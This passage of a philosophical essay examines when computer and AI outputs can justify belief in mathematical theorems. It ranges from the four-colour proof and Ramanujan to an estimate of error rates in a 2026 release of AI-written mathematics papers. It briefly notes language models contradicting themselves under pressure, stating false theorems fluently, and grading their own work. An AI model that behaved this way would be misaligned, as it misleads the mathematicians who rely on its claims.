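The program is less like memory than like the unconscious process that tells you at a glance that 3 does not divide 1,009. Memory only keeps a lemma that you have already proved, but the program produced results that nobody had before. The unconscious process also does new work that you can't observe, and most people would be content to rely on it. If Burge is right, it matters little that Appel and Haken's calculation took place outside their heads.

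People test computers, and tests are empirical, so our belief in a computer proof may seem to rest on empirical evidence. Duede and Davey answer that tests establish that a device can do our reasoning for us, and that once we are confident of this, we believe the result because of the reasoning. This is plausible for some tests. An eye test may give you the confidence to read small print, but its result doesn't become a premise in every proof you then read.

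It is less plausible for new software. Programmers know that a new program of any size usually contains mistakes, so there is reason to doubt its first output. Appel and Haken needed tests to remove that doubt. Knowledge that depends on evidence removing a doubt counts as empirical in the case of the two professors, and the same should apply here. So Appel and Haken's warrant in 1976 was probably partly empirical, even if Burge is right about resources for reason.

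A proof that the program is correct can remove the same doubt without tests. McCarthy asked for such a proof, and Gonthier supplied one. Gonthier's readers have to trust Coq, which is also a program, but its kernel is short enough for people to study. They also have to trust the hardware, but processors fail so rarely that nobody has a standing reason to suspect a particular run. Burge's account therefore fits Gonthier's 2005 proof better than the earlier proof he was writing about.

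Burge linked computer proof to the problem of other minds using his earlier idea that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source. Graham explains that on this view, understanding an assertion gives you a warrant to believe that somebody made it, because an assertion requires an asserter, just as a thought requires a thinker. You would still have to look around to find out who it was. At the time, Burge thought that such a warrant could be a priori, so you could have some a priori warrant for believing in another mind. Philosophers have often held that you must infer the existence of other minds from how bodies behave.

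A printout is an awkward case for this idea, since hardly anyone thinks the computer had a mind. The reasoning seems to have come from Appel, Haken and John Koch, who worked with them on the programs. But whether the printout deserves belief depends on what the program was doing, and intelligibility alone is little evidence of that. A program stuck in a loop could print "reducible" 1,834 times, and its printout would still be intelligible and have people behind it.

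### Understanding the program

Duede and Davey argue that Appel and Haken were entitled to rely on the computer because it mechanised reasoning that they understood. Appel and Haken could in principle have said at any moment which configuration the program was checking and what stage the check had reached. Duede and Davey call a computation *mathematically transparent* when its users understand both the procedure it follows and how its code carries that procedure out, even if they could never follow every step of a run. They take the distinction between these two kinds of understanding from Kathleen Creel.

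Duede and Davey say that the program did exactly what Appel and Haken might have done, only faster and without tiring. Their description of the check needs correcting, but the claim is still true, because Birkhoff checked a ring of six by hand and a person could check the larger rings the same way, given a few centuries.

Requiring you to understand the program does change the kind of warrant you have. You can then justify trusting the method by giving reasons, such as that a configuration is reducible if every colouring of its ring either extends inwards or can be turned into one that does by swapping colours. But you still rely on the machine to have carried out the method, and for that you have only an entitlement. Long division involves the same mixture of justification and entitlement.

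Whether someone has this kind of entitlement to believe the printout also depends on how well they understand the code. Koch understood it better than most mathematicians who accepted the theorem, but a newspaper reader in 1976 understood none of it, so on this account he had no such entitlement. He, like anyone else who doesn't understand the code, could only rely on people who did. Their understanding gave him a reason to trust them, but he still faced all the difficulties of taking a mathematician's word.

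The dispute with Tymoczko also matters for calculations much larger than this one. If your warrant comes from the past successes of computer programs, it weakens as the new calculation becomes less like the old ones. If it comes from understanding the procedure, the method is just as good in a run a thousand times longer, although the machine has more time to go wrong. Suppose an undetected hardware error occurs on average once in 100,000 hours. A run of 1,200 hours then has about a 1 per cent chance of containing one, while a run a thousand times longer will probably contain about a dozen. This would be a reason to doubt the longer run and to repeat it on different machines.

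### McEvoy, and Johansen and Misfeldt

In *The epistemological status of computer-assisted proofs* (2008), the philosopher Mark McEvoy defends the a priori status of such proofs more broadly. He rejects four arguments for the opposite view: that people can't survey some of these proofs, that accepting them involves empirical claims about the reliability of computers, that the computer or the program may contain errors, and that using a computer brings an experiment into mathematics.

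McEvoy seems right that the possibility of error proves nothing, since people also make mistakes in calculations that everybody counts as a priori. The argument from surveyability is not much better. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up more than ten thousand pages by about a hundred mathematicians, and hardly anyone has read it all, even though its length is not due to a computer. (One might conclude that individual mathematicians know that theorem partly by testimony, but then the problem is relying on others, not length.) Running the program may be an experiment on the machine, but it is not an experiment on maps. The outcome of an ordinary experiment depends on how the world happens to be, whereas mathematics alone determines what the program will print if the machine works properly.

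The reliability argument is harder to dismiss. Johansen and Misfeldt (2016), in *Computers as a Source of A Posteriori Knowledge in Mathematics*, agree with McEvoy that the older literature was deficient, but argue that his defence of the a priori fails. They also complain that the debate oversimplifies several concepts. This complaint has some merit. Tymoczko, for one, used "a priori" loosely, applying it in a single sentence to truths that are immediately evident, truths that people stipulate, and truths known by reason without experience.

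Much of the disagreement goes away if one separates the calculation from a person's access to it. Every step in checking a ring of fourteen may be pure mathematics, so that anyone who worked through the steps would know the result a priori, but it doesn't follow that someone who only reads the result knows it a priori too. To defend the claim that Appel and Haken themselves knew the theorem a priori, one therefore has to explain how the reader knows the result, as well as how the proof works. Burge tried to do this, so his later change of mind about testimony matters here.

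### Printouts after Burge's change of mind

Burge calls testimony partly empirical because hearers depend on their senses to get the words right, and the same reason seems to apply to printouts. If a printout lists configuration 734 as "irreducible" but the first two letters have faded, you will read "reducible" and believe something false. You will never see for yourself whether configuration 734 is reducible, so you depend on reading the word correctly.

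It isn't clear whether Burge drew this conclusion. His 2013 collection reprints the paper on computer proof, but it also reprints "Content Preservation", whose claim about a priori knowledge from testimony he withdraws in a postscript there. The reprinting is therefore little evidence of which parts of the computer paper he still accepted. Begby's review of the collection presents the retraction as a point about what people tell one another and does not say that it covers computers. But Graham lists the computer paper among Burge's works on beliefs that people form by understanding language, and Burge used the same notion of presenting something as true for printouts and for speakers. If reading or hearing a person's words makes the warrant partly empirical, it is hard to see why reading a machine's words would not.

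This would not make Tymoczko right. He thought the theorem was empirical because people who believed it needed a premise that computers are reliable. On Burge's later view, they still need no such premise, and the empirical element comes only from reading the output. Burge could therefore give up the term "a priori" and keep most of his reply.

However, Duede and Davey count reading your own notes as a resource for reason, just like memory. Suppose you wrote down yesterday that dividing 1,009 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, and today you have forgotten doing the division. You now depend on having read the note correctly, just as Appel and Haken depended on having read the printout correctly. If that makes their warrant slightly empirical, it does the same to yours and to the warrant for most long written proofs.

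## Sources whose methods no one can follow

Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing, even though they could not follow every step. G. H. Hardy, a mathematician at Cambridge, understood his source far less well. In January 1913 he received pages of formulas, without proofs, from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk at the Port Trust in Madras. Hardy correctly decided that some of the strangest formulas had to be true, although he had neither a proof of them nor a record of Ramanujan's past successes.

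### Ramanujan's letter

Hardy (1940), in *Ramanujan*, describes his reactions to fifteen of Ramanujan's statements. One was a classical formula of Laplace's, and another had appeared in a paper of 1907. Hardy managed to prove two definite integrals, with more trouble than he had expected. He found the infinite series more intriguing, and most of them were much harder than they looked. Three formulas about continued fractions, whose denominators contain further fractions without end, defeated him completely. One of them is

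1 / (1 + e^(−2π) / (1 + e^(−4π) / (1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) × e^(2π/5).

Hardy had never seen anything like three of the formulas Ramanujan sent him. He concluded that they must be true because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". He also considered whether Ramanujan might be a fraud, but decided that great mathematicians are more common than frauds of such skill. L. J. Rogers and G. N. Watson later found proofs of the formulas.

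Checking the formula numerically strengthens Hardy's argument. A calculator gives 0.998136 for both sides. Changing the exponent on the right from 2π/5 to 3π/8 lowers that side to 0.92. Someone making up formulas out of √5, e and π would be very unlikely to produce one whose sides agreed so closely, so the best explanation is that Ramanujan had found something.

This gave Hardy a justification for his belief, but a partly empirical one, since it included views about what people can invent and how common frauds are. It was also of little use to anyone but an expert, because someone who can't tell a deep identity from a random string of symbols has no reason to be impressed by either. According to the IMA's *Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920)* (2020), Ramanujan had already written to three other English mathematicians, one of whom sent a faintly encouraging reply while the other two did not answer.

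Hardy told Ramanujan that he needed to see proofs of some of his results. His reply, quoted in MacTutor's *8th February*, sorted the results into those already known, those that were curious, and those that seemed new and important. Ramanujan's answer, which appears in Hardy's obituary notice, *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921), appealed to a track record. He asked Hardy to verify the results and, if they agreed with Hardy's own, to grant that there might be some truth in the method behind them. In an April letter, *S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy* (1913), Ramanujan explained that the novelty of his method had made him shy of describing it.

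### What Ramanujan got wrong

One of Ramanujan's other claims took just as much imagination to invent, and it is false. If you expand 1/(1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …) in powers of x, you get 1 + 2x + 4x² + 8x³ + 14x⁴ and so on. Ramanujan said that the coefficient of xⁿ is the whole number nearest to

(1/4n) × (cosh(π√n) − sinh(π√n)/(π√n)),

where cosh and sinh are the hyperbolic cosine and sine. This works for every n from 1 to 19. For n = 20 the expression comes to about 7,336.52, which rounds to 7,337, but the coefficient is 7,336. As Hardy says, the formula is a genuine approximation, though not as close as Ramanujan thought. The mistake was a fruitful one, because it led to their joint work on the number of ways of writing a whole number as a sum.

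Ramanujan's claims about primes were worse. He said he had a function that gave the number of primes below x, with an error that stayed small however large x became. He expected it to be exactly right in most cases up to 100 million, and out by 1 or 2 in the others. But it is out by 88 at 10 million and by 228 at 90 million. The only tests he reported were at 50, 300 and 1,000, where the error is at most 0.2.

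He also claimed that primes one less than a multiple of 4 outnumber those one more than a multiple of 4, by a margin that grows without limit. Below 100 they lead by 13 to 11. But the other kind takes the lead at 26,861, and the lead changes infinitely many times after that.

Ramanujan had an argument for these claims, and after he came to England he showed it to Hardy, who found that it relied on two false propositions. One ignored a small, persistent oscillation in the value of a certain series. The argument still led to the prime number theorem, which correctly gives the number of primes below x as roughly x divided by its natural logarithm. Because that result was right, Hardy could discover that the method was unsound only by seeing the method itself.

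Hardy's argument worked for the continued fractions because a false exact identity usually fails in the first few decimal places. It did not work for the primes because a claim about how large an error can ever become is mostly about numbers nobody has examined, so it can be false and still pass every check anyone makes. Gauss, for example, thought it highly probable that a certain well-known estimate always exceeds the number of primes, at least for large numbers. By 1940 this had held in every count, up to a thousand million, but Hardy's colleague J. E. Littlewood had already proved Gauss wrong. The character of a result is therefore good evidence for it only where false results of that character are rare.

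### "Simon says"

Tymoczko's 1979 paper on the four-colour theorem includes a story about a source whom people trust because of who he is. Mathematics on Mars develops much as it did on Earth until a genius called Simon arrives. He proves many results in the usual way, but then begins to write that a proof is too long to include and that he has verified it. At first he does this only for lemmas that involve checking many cases, but later also for abstract lemmas and whole theorems. Other Martians can often prove these results themselves, but they also accept the ones they can't prove, and "Simon says" becomes a recognised way to justify a theorem.

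Tymoczko thought that the Martians were no longer doing mathematics, because "Simon says" is an appeal to authority. He illustrated this with variations on the story. In one, Simon is a mystic who teaches that good Martians can see the answers. In another, he is a revered political leader. In a third, his colleagues start writing "Simon says" when he has said nothing.

He then argued that "by computer" has the same logical form as "Simon says". If we accept one and reject the other, it must be because we have evidence that computers are reliable and none that Simon is. So evidence about computers must be part of our grounds for the four-colour theorem. Some mathematicians made a similar complaint, asking how accepting the proof differed from believing something because John von Neumann said so.

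Tymoczko's story doesn't quite fit his argument. The Martians do have evidence about Simon, since they have often proved what he told them. One can object that the theorems they proved were probably the easier ones, but that only weakens Simon's record.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with what people need in order to know that they have one. A proof doesn't have to be checkable by a person, and computers just give people a new way to check proofs. On this view, Simon's proofs may be perfectly good even though the Martians can't tell whether they are. Teller seems right about the concept of proof, but he leaves open what would justify the Martians in believing a theorem. Philosophers also brought Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments into the dispute (Secco and Pereira 2017). By that distinction, consulting Simon looks like an experiment,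 because the Martians find out only what Simon will say.

Burge's view of computer proof suggests a more direct reply, that Appel and Haken understood their program while the Martians don't understand Simon. According to a preprint of Duede and Davey's paper, Burge considered a mathematical genius whose explanations are too opaque for anyone to really understand the reasoning. He held that we would not have the kind of a priori warrant for believing the genius that Appel and Haken had for believing their computer, though a strong enough record could give us an inductive warrant. Duede and Davey add that a belief with only inductive support would not be mathematical knowledge.

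This is hard to reconcile with Burge's Acceptance Principle, which entitles you by default to believe any rational speaker you understand. The Martians understand Simon's theorems. They can't follow his reasons, but the Principle doesn't require them to. Burge can resolve the conflict by distinguishing two ways of being entitled to believe a source. You can be entitled to believe a computer because it does your reasoning for you, and to believe a speaker because she is rational and presents something as true. The Martians aren't entitled to believe Simon in the first way, but they may be in the second.

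### A network with a perfect score

Duede and Davey's own example is a neural network, a program that adjusts a very large number of internal values, called weights, until its answers match those in a set of training examples. A mathematician trains one on graphs that are known to be four-colourable and graphs that are known not to be. She then tests it on graphs it has not met before, and it gets every one right. Finally she runs it on Appel and Haken's 1,834 configurations, and within minutes it has classified them all as four-colourable. (To help prove the theorem, it would have to classify them as reducible, but the example works equally well with a network trained to do that.)

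Duede and Davey think that she now has only a strong inductive justification, because the network is opaque. They rely on Creel's account of transparency, which has three levels (Duede 2022, *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*). Duede and Davey require the two levels that Appel and Haken's program had. *Algorithmic* transparency means that people can establish the rules leading from input to output, and *structural* transparency means that they can see how the code or the weights carry out those rules. The third level concerns what happens in a particular run.

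People understand how to train a network, and students often write training programs as an exercise. Anyone with access to the trained network can look up every weight. But nobody can say what rule the network applies to a graph, so nobody can say how the weights carry out that rule. You might know that the network is now evaluating configuration 734 and still have no idea how it does so.

Some networks are less opaque than this. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network does addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network treats the numbers as rotations and combines them using trigonometric identities. How opaque a network is therefore depends partly on how much work people have put into understanding it, though large networks remain mostly opaque.

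Duede and Davey's first main claim is that you can get a priori mathematical knowledge directly from a computer's output only if what the computer does is transparent to you. An opaque system can give you at most an inductively justified belief. If it also gives you a proof or a counterexample, you can check that and come to know the result a priori, but then your knowledge comes from the checking. For instance, the network might classify one configuration as not four-colourable, and you might confirm this by hand. (They go on to argue that a transparent program could do the checking for you.)

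Duede and Davey give a real example of such checking. A cap set is a collection of points, no three of them on a line, in a grid that has three positions along each dimension and wraps round at its edges. In 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a language model to write and improve programs that construct cap sets, and found a cap set with 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Duede and Davey say that a mathematician can easily check it. That is true if she can exploit some pattern in the set. Otherwise she has to check, for each of the 130,816 pairs of points, that the third point on their line is missing, which would take about 270 eight-hour days at one pair a minute. In practice she would use a program, and her warrant would then resemble Appel and Haken's.

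A perfect score on 10,000 test graphs would give only limited inductive warrant for trusting the four-colour network on the proof's 1,834 configurations. A network that makes mistakes on 3 graphs in 10,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score, and about a 42 per cent chance of making at least one mistake on the configurations. A single mistake could ruin the proof. The 42 per cent figure assumes that the configurations are like the test graphs. Duede notes that good test results support confidence in a network when the test cases are a random sample of the kind of data it learned from. Appel and Haken chose their configurations for a special purpose, so the configurations are nothing like a random sample.

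Mathematicians can also use opaque networks without trusting their outputs. Duede describes work from 2021 in which mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from various geometric properties. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, so the signature was probably connected to the geometric properties. The mathematicians identified the properties that most affected the predictions and formed a conjecture. They then found counterexamples, revised the conjecture and proved the revised version. Duede places the network in the context of discovery, where a suggestion only needs to be worth pursuing. The justification for the theorem came entirely from the proof.

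### Whether transparency is too much to ask

Duede and Davey leave out one kind of warrant, an expert's judgment of the output itself. Hardy could not follow Ramanujan's methods, but he believed the continued fractions because of the formulas themselves, not because of Ramanujan's past successes. So an opaque source can sometimes justify belief without a proof or a track record, if its output is rich enough to judge and the reader is expert enough to judge it. The four-colour network only outputs "yes" 1,834 times, which does not give an expert enough to judge.

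Hardy's reasoning does not carry over easily to a system that produces formulas. It was reasonable to think that no human being would invent Ramanujan's continued fractions unless they were true. But a program can generate a million formulas in an afternoon and print only those that agree with a calculation to ten decimal places. The printed formulas may well be true, but the evidence for them is their agreement with the calculation rather than the difficulty of inventing them.

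Human minds are opaque too, which is a more serious problem for the first main claim. Nobody can say what procedure the woman on the train used to find her proof, let alone how her neurons carried it out. She may not know herself, since mathematicians often can't explain where an idea came from. If opacity limits you to an inductive warrant, you have no right to believe her until you know her record.

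Duede and Davey could accept this, as they do for the opaque genius. But your own mind is also opaque to you. You have no idea how your brain stored the fact that 1,009 isn't divisible by 7, or how it recovers that fact when you need it. Memory fails both of Creel's conditions, yet it is Duede and Davey's main example of a resource that you may rely on a priori. So such a resource doesn't have to be transparent.

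Duede and Davey might answer that memory is already part of your reason, whereas a machine counts as part of it only if it does what you would have done. This is the best defence of the transparency condition, and it explains why Appel and Haken's program qualifies. But it must also explain why the boundary of your reason should be your own head. Burge argued for trusting computers by extending what he had said about memory, and Duede and Davey follow him. Since they rely on the similarity between memory and computers, they need a principled difference between memory and the network to justify excluding the network.

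One possible difference is that people can reason about matters for which memory and calculation are adequate, while a network may have picked up a shortcut that works only on its training examples. That risk is real, but people use shortcuts too, as Ramanujan did with the primes. The risk is also a reason to think that opaque systems are less reliable, which is an empirical question, but it doesn't show that opacity itself prevents a priori warrant. Transparency seems to be one way to have such a warrant. Claiming that it is the only way requires rejecting Burge's view of testimony or showing that his view doesn't apply to machines.

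### Whether an AI system can tell you anything

For that view to apply, a machine has to be a rational source and has to present things as true. A source can be rational without presenting anything as true, as when a mathematician mutters possible lemmas to herself.

*Computational Beliefs* (Grindrod 2019) argues that the output of a machine-learning system is not testimony. Its examples are a map that warns you of a traffic jam, a program that detects cancer in a scan, and an online translator. Such systems have no beliefs in any ordinary sense, and they can't communicate, because communication requires intentions. Grindrod therefore classes them as instruments, like thermometers, and holds that you need some positive reason to believe an instrument. He thinks such reasons are easy to find. You may have used the map before, a friend may have recommended it, or you may know that the company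 would not have released it if it didn't work.

To support this, Grindrod imagines an app that turns up on a philosopher's phone and reports that someone in California has read his paper and was not particularly impressed. The app gives no hint of how it works or who made it. Grindrod says the philosopher has no default justification for believing it, which is plausible. But if a stranger stopped the philosopher in the street and told him the same thing, he would probably wonder how she could know. The example may show only that people need an explanation for some claims, whoever or whatever makes them.

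Language models are also less like thermometers than Grindrod's examples are, because they can give reasons and revise an answer when someone points out a mistake. Grindrod argues that apps are steadier than people because they have no intention to mislead, but tests of honesty have since found cases of language models contradicting their earlier statements under pressure.

In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn offer probably the strongest argument that even language models don't assert anything. They require that a speaker's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that those who deal with the speaker can sanction it for getting things wrong. Butlin and Viebahn think that models trained to be correct may meet the first requirement but fail the second. If the woman on the train misleads you, you can complain, and she may lose your respect and mind losing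 it. A developer can retrain a model that gives false answers, but that is more like recalibrating an instrument than sanctioning a speaker. Grindrod makes the related point that machine learning creates gaps in responsibility, since the user isn't to blame when the map's calculation goes wrong.

A hearer's warrant for believing a speaker may not depend on whether the speaker can be sanctioned. A being that cared only about truth, and not about what anyone thought of it, would be an excellent source. You would have no less reason to believe its statements even if, as Butlin and Viebahn could say, they were not assertions.

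Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that language models have beliefs, knowledge and intentions. They start from what the models observably do, such as answering questions and making suggestions. They reason that if a system answers your question, it knows something, and if it knows something, it has beliefs. They reject the objection that a model is just a machine for predicting words, since a low-level description of a brain would leave out beliefs too. They also don't think the models' mistakes count against their view, because people also make things up and reason badly.

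Cappelen and Dever can reply to the objection that a model "answers" questions only as a calculator does, and that the argument therefore assumes its conclusion. Unlike a calculator, a model can give an argument for a lemma, recognise a gap when you describe it, and either repair the argument or withdraw the lemma. When a person does this, we take it as excellent evidence that she is responding to reasons.

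Burge's argument gives some support to each side. It covers nonhuman sources, but it relies on intelligible messages as signs of a rational source, and these were good signs when only people produced fluent prose. A language model learns to write from an enormous amount of text by rational people, so its prose could be fluent even if nothing in the model responded to reasons. Fluency is therefore poor evidence that a model is rational, and its responses to objections are better evidence. Grindrod seems right about maps and scans. The question is open for language models, and the answer may differ between models.

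If Cappelen and Dever are right, you may be entitled to take a model's word that 1,009 is prime, just as you may take your friend's. That entitlement would give you little support for believing a theorem that nobody can check. Language models sometimes state false theorems as fluently as true ones, and anyone who knows this has a reason to doubt the next surprising theorem. The Martians would be in the same position if they learned that Simon was sometimes wrong. They could go on believing him only if they had evidence about how often he was right on similarly difficult problems, or if he showed them his proofs and they found a way to check them.

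## What a track record supports in OpenAI's release of October 2026

Language models sometimes state false theorems, so anyone thinking of relying on one would want to know how often. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers from an unreleased model, which gives mathematicians plenty of material for estimating its error rate. If past successes can ever justify believing a theorem you can't check, a record of this size should be enough.

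### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives no total for the results, and other people's counts differ because they counted different things. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI describes 63 per cent of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and says the model solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a later count of 377 results from Quanta Magazine, which may have used a later version of the collection or divided it up differently.

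*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI said that one exception to its standard procedure was a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a long step towards the Riemann hypothesis.

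Many papers came with code in Lean, a proof checker. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete formal proof at 42 per cent, or about 156 if they meant 42 per cent of the 372 problems. A month later Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gave higher figures in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He wrote that around 45 per cent of the 722 papers (about 325) had some Lean code, as did 290 theorems. These two figures are consistent if some papers share a theorem. They may be higher than the earlier one because he included incomplete code, and because OpenAI had promised to keep adding more.

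For about 38 of the 290 theorems, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more. For the remaining 252 or so, the code may establish the main result if it passes further tests that nobody had yet run systematically.

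On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used.

### From three withdrawals to an error rate

Three withdrawals in 722 papers come to 0.4 per cent. The true error rate can't be lower than this, but it could be much higher, because people find mistakes only in papers they read closely, and hardly anyone can have read many of these in a day. Leech and colleagues report that another 14 papers had needed repairs by 10 October. Counting those, at least 17 papers, or 2.4 per cent, had something wrong with them when OpenAI published them.

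(A faulty paper can still have a true theorem. Kempe's proof failed, but four colours are enough. The share of false theorems is therefore probably lower than the share of faulty papers, though anyone who believed a theorem only because of a faulty paper has lost her reason for believing it.)

Estimating the error rate would require a random sample. Suppose referees choose 50 of the 722 papers at random, check every line, and find no errors. If 6 per cent of the papers were faulty, the chance of this result would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 6 per cent, which means that some 43 of the 722 papers could still be wrong. In general, the bound after n faultless checks is roughly 3/n.

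The same sample would give good support to any one paper. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every error rate as equally likely before the checks, gives the next paper drawn at random a probability of 51/52, or 98 per cent, of being correct. On the same assumption, the probability that all of the remaining 672 papers are correct is only 51/723, or 7 per cent. You could therefore reasonably believe any paper you picked up and still be fairly sure that the collection contained mistakes.

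The mistakes matter more when one theorem depends on others. If a result rests on 20 unchecked lemmas, each 99 per cent likely to be right, and the mistakes are independent, the probability that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. It would be 80 per cent if no two mistakes ever occurred together, and 99 per cent if they always did. Assuming independence, each lemma would have to be 99.95 per cent likely to be right to give a 99 per cent probability that all 20 are. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 6,000 checks with no mistakes found to support that much confidence in a lemma.

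Some results in OpenAI's release depend on one another in this way. A 62-page paper is about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof uses two other new papers from the release, and no one had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers were 94 per cent likely to be right, the lowest rate that a sample of 50 with no errors would allow, the result would be about 83 per cent likely to be right. One wrong sign was also enough to spoil three papers, so 722 papers provide less evidence of how the model will do next than 722 independent trials would.

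### Checked papers and unchecked ones

These calculations assume that referees choose papers at random. In practice, mathematicians choose papers that interest them and they can read. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, all experts in formal proof, call most of the write-ups impenetrable. The papers that people manage to check are therefore likely to be the clearer ones.

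For example, suppose 600 of the papers are easy, with an error rate of 1 per cent, and the other 122 are hard, with an error rate of 20 per cent. If referees check 50 easy papers, they have a 60 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. If they check 50 papers chosen at random from all 722, the chance is about 12 per cent. A clean record on the easy papers would be genuine, but it would not be evidence about the hard ones.

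The papers with formal proofs have a similar sampling problem. You can't complete a formal proof by following an argument with a gap in it, so faulty papers tend to be left without one. The success of the formalized papers is therefore poor evidence about the rest. In notes quoted in Fortnow (2026), *OpenAI Math Collection*, OpenAI warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

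When OpenAI published ten proofs in August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that it hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. For October, we know that roughly 3,600 problems did not lead to a published result, but we would also need to know how the model failed. If it reported each time that it was stuck, that is impressive, because a source that reliably reports its failures is much easier to trust. If it produced thousands of bad proofs and OpenAI threw them out, the record reflects the model combined with OpenAI's filter, and people who use the model without the filter can't rely on that record.

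### When the model changes

A mathematician changes gradually over a forty-year career, but a company can replace an AI model overnight. The August proofs in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came from an internal version of a model called Astra. The October papers came from what OpenAI called an internal frontier model, which it had not yet released. People who buy access to a later model may get one that OpenAI has trained further or runs under a different procedure.

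A success rate can depend as much on the procedure as on the model. Leech and colleagues compare October's success rate of 372 in about 4,000, or 9 per cent, with the 45 per cent that OpenAI had reported in an earlier announcement. They infer from the modest computing cost that OpenAI did not repeat its earlier use of swarms of 10,000 agents. Harder problems might also explain the drop. Neither figure is an error rate, and both are hard to interpret without knowing the conditions that produced them.

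A new version will often be better, and then the old record understates how far you can trust it. But extra training can improve a model's average performance while making it worse at some tasks, or better at writing persuasive arguments for false lemmas. To apply the old record to the new version, you need a reason from outside that record to think the change didn't harm the abilities you are relying on.

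### When the source grades itself

In August the model also helped to check its own work. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people wrote up the arguments with help from the model that had found them, and the same model then formalized them. A file that came with the proofs listed their review status as "agent-reviewed", according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

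This is less circular than it sounds, because Lean's kernel rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it. But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Someone has to judge that, and if the model does, its own opinion becomes part of its track record. Avigad and colleagues say that many of the written and formal versions in the October release differ, some significantly.

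In the extreme case, the model's own statements would be the only evidence that it was right. Suppose you believe each of the 722 theorems because the model stated it. Since you also know that the model stated it, you can count 722 correct statements and conclude that the model never makes mistakes. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Jonathan Vogel (2000), in *Reliabilism Leveled*, gave the example of Roxanne, who believes her car's petrol gauge without knowing whether it works. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge is correct. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she can't have learned this from its readings alone, and she has never checked the tank.

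Vogel's target was *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified, or counts as knowledge, if a reliable process produced it. A reliable process produced Roxanne's beliefs about the tank, and her later steps look like ordinary logic and induction. Stewart Cohen (2002) argued in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* that the same problem affects any theory on which a source can give you knowledge before you know that the source is reliable. In one of Cohen's examples, a child asks his father whether the father's colour vision is reliable. The father looks at a series of coloured slides, and for each one he notes its colour, notes that he believes it is that colour, and congratulates himself on being right.

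Burge's entitlement seems to be exposed to this objection too. If it covers language models, nothing seems to stop you from awarding the model 722 out of 722. Requiring evidence of reliability before any trust would prevent this, but then Reid's children could never start learning. It seems better to keep the entitlement and limit what you can conclude from it. Michael Titelbaum (2010) observed that Roxanne's investigation could not have counted against the gauge, because she would have scored it as right whatever it read. A test that a source could not have failed gives you no reason to think the source is reliable, even if you were entitled to believe every reading.

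Self-grading can be useful when the source makes mistakes. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's papers are wrong, and the model reviews them all in a fresh session. It passes every correct paper and catches half of the wrong ones. Among the papers that pass, 5 in 95 are wrong, so the error rate falls to about 5 per cent. If the model has the same blind spots it had when it wrote the papers and catches only a tenth of the wrong ones, the rate falls only to about 9 per cent. The model's reviews alone can't show which figure is closer. That requires planting mistakes in the papers or comparing the reviews with someone else's.

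William Alston (1986) called it *epistemic circularity* when you have to rely on a source to get the premises of an argument that the source is reliable. Such an argument doesn't beg the question in the usual way, because its conclusion isn't among its premises. Alston thought that every good argument for trusting the senses has this fault, but that such an argument can still justify its conclusion if the source is reliable. He later conceded that this doesn't help much in choosing between sources, because people who consult crystal balls could argue in the same way.

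You can test a language model without relying on it, by using referees, older programs or Lean's kernel, whereas you can't test your senses as a whole without relying on them. The circularity is therefore avoidable for language models, at least while there is enough independent checking, but it gets harder to avoid as models do more of the work. For example, the company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in which some 5,600 lines of an AI-written library supply the definitions that the theorem needs. Buzzard says on Xena that he has met nobody who claims to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. He thinks that by far the best evidence that the theorem's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

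That sounds like Roxanne's reasoning, but it is better because the statement could have failed this test. A small slip in one of those definitions would probably make the classification false, and then the kernel would reject every proof. The test is weaker against a slip that makes the theorem easier, and only a reader who understands the definitions can rule that out.

### Reliability without transparency

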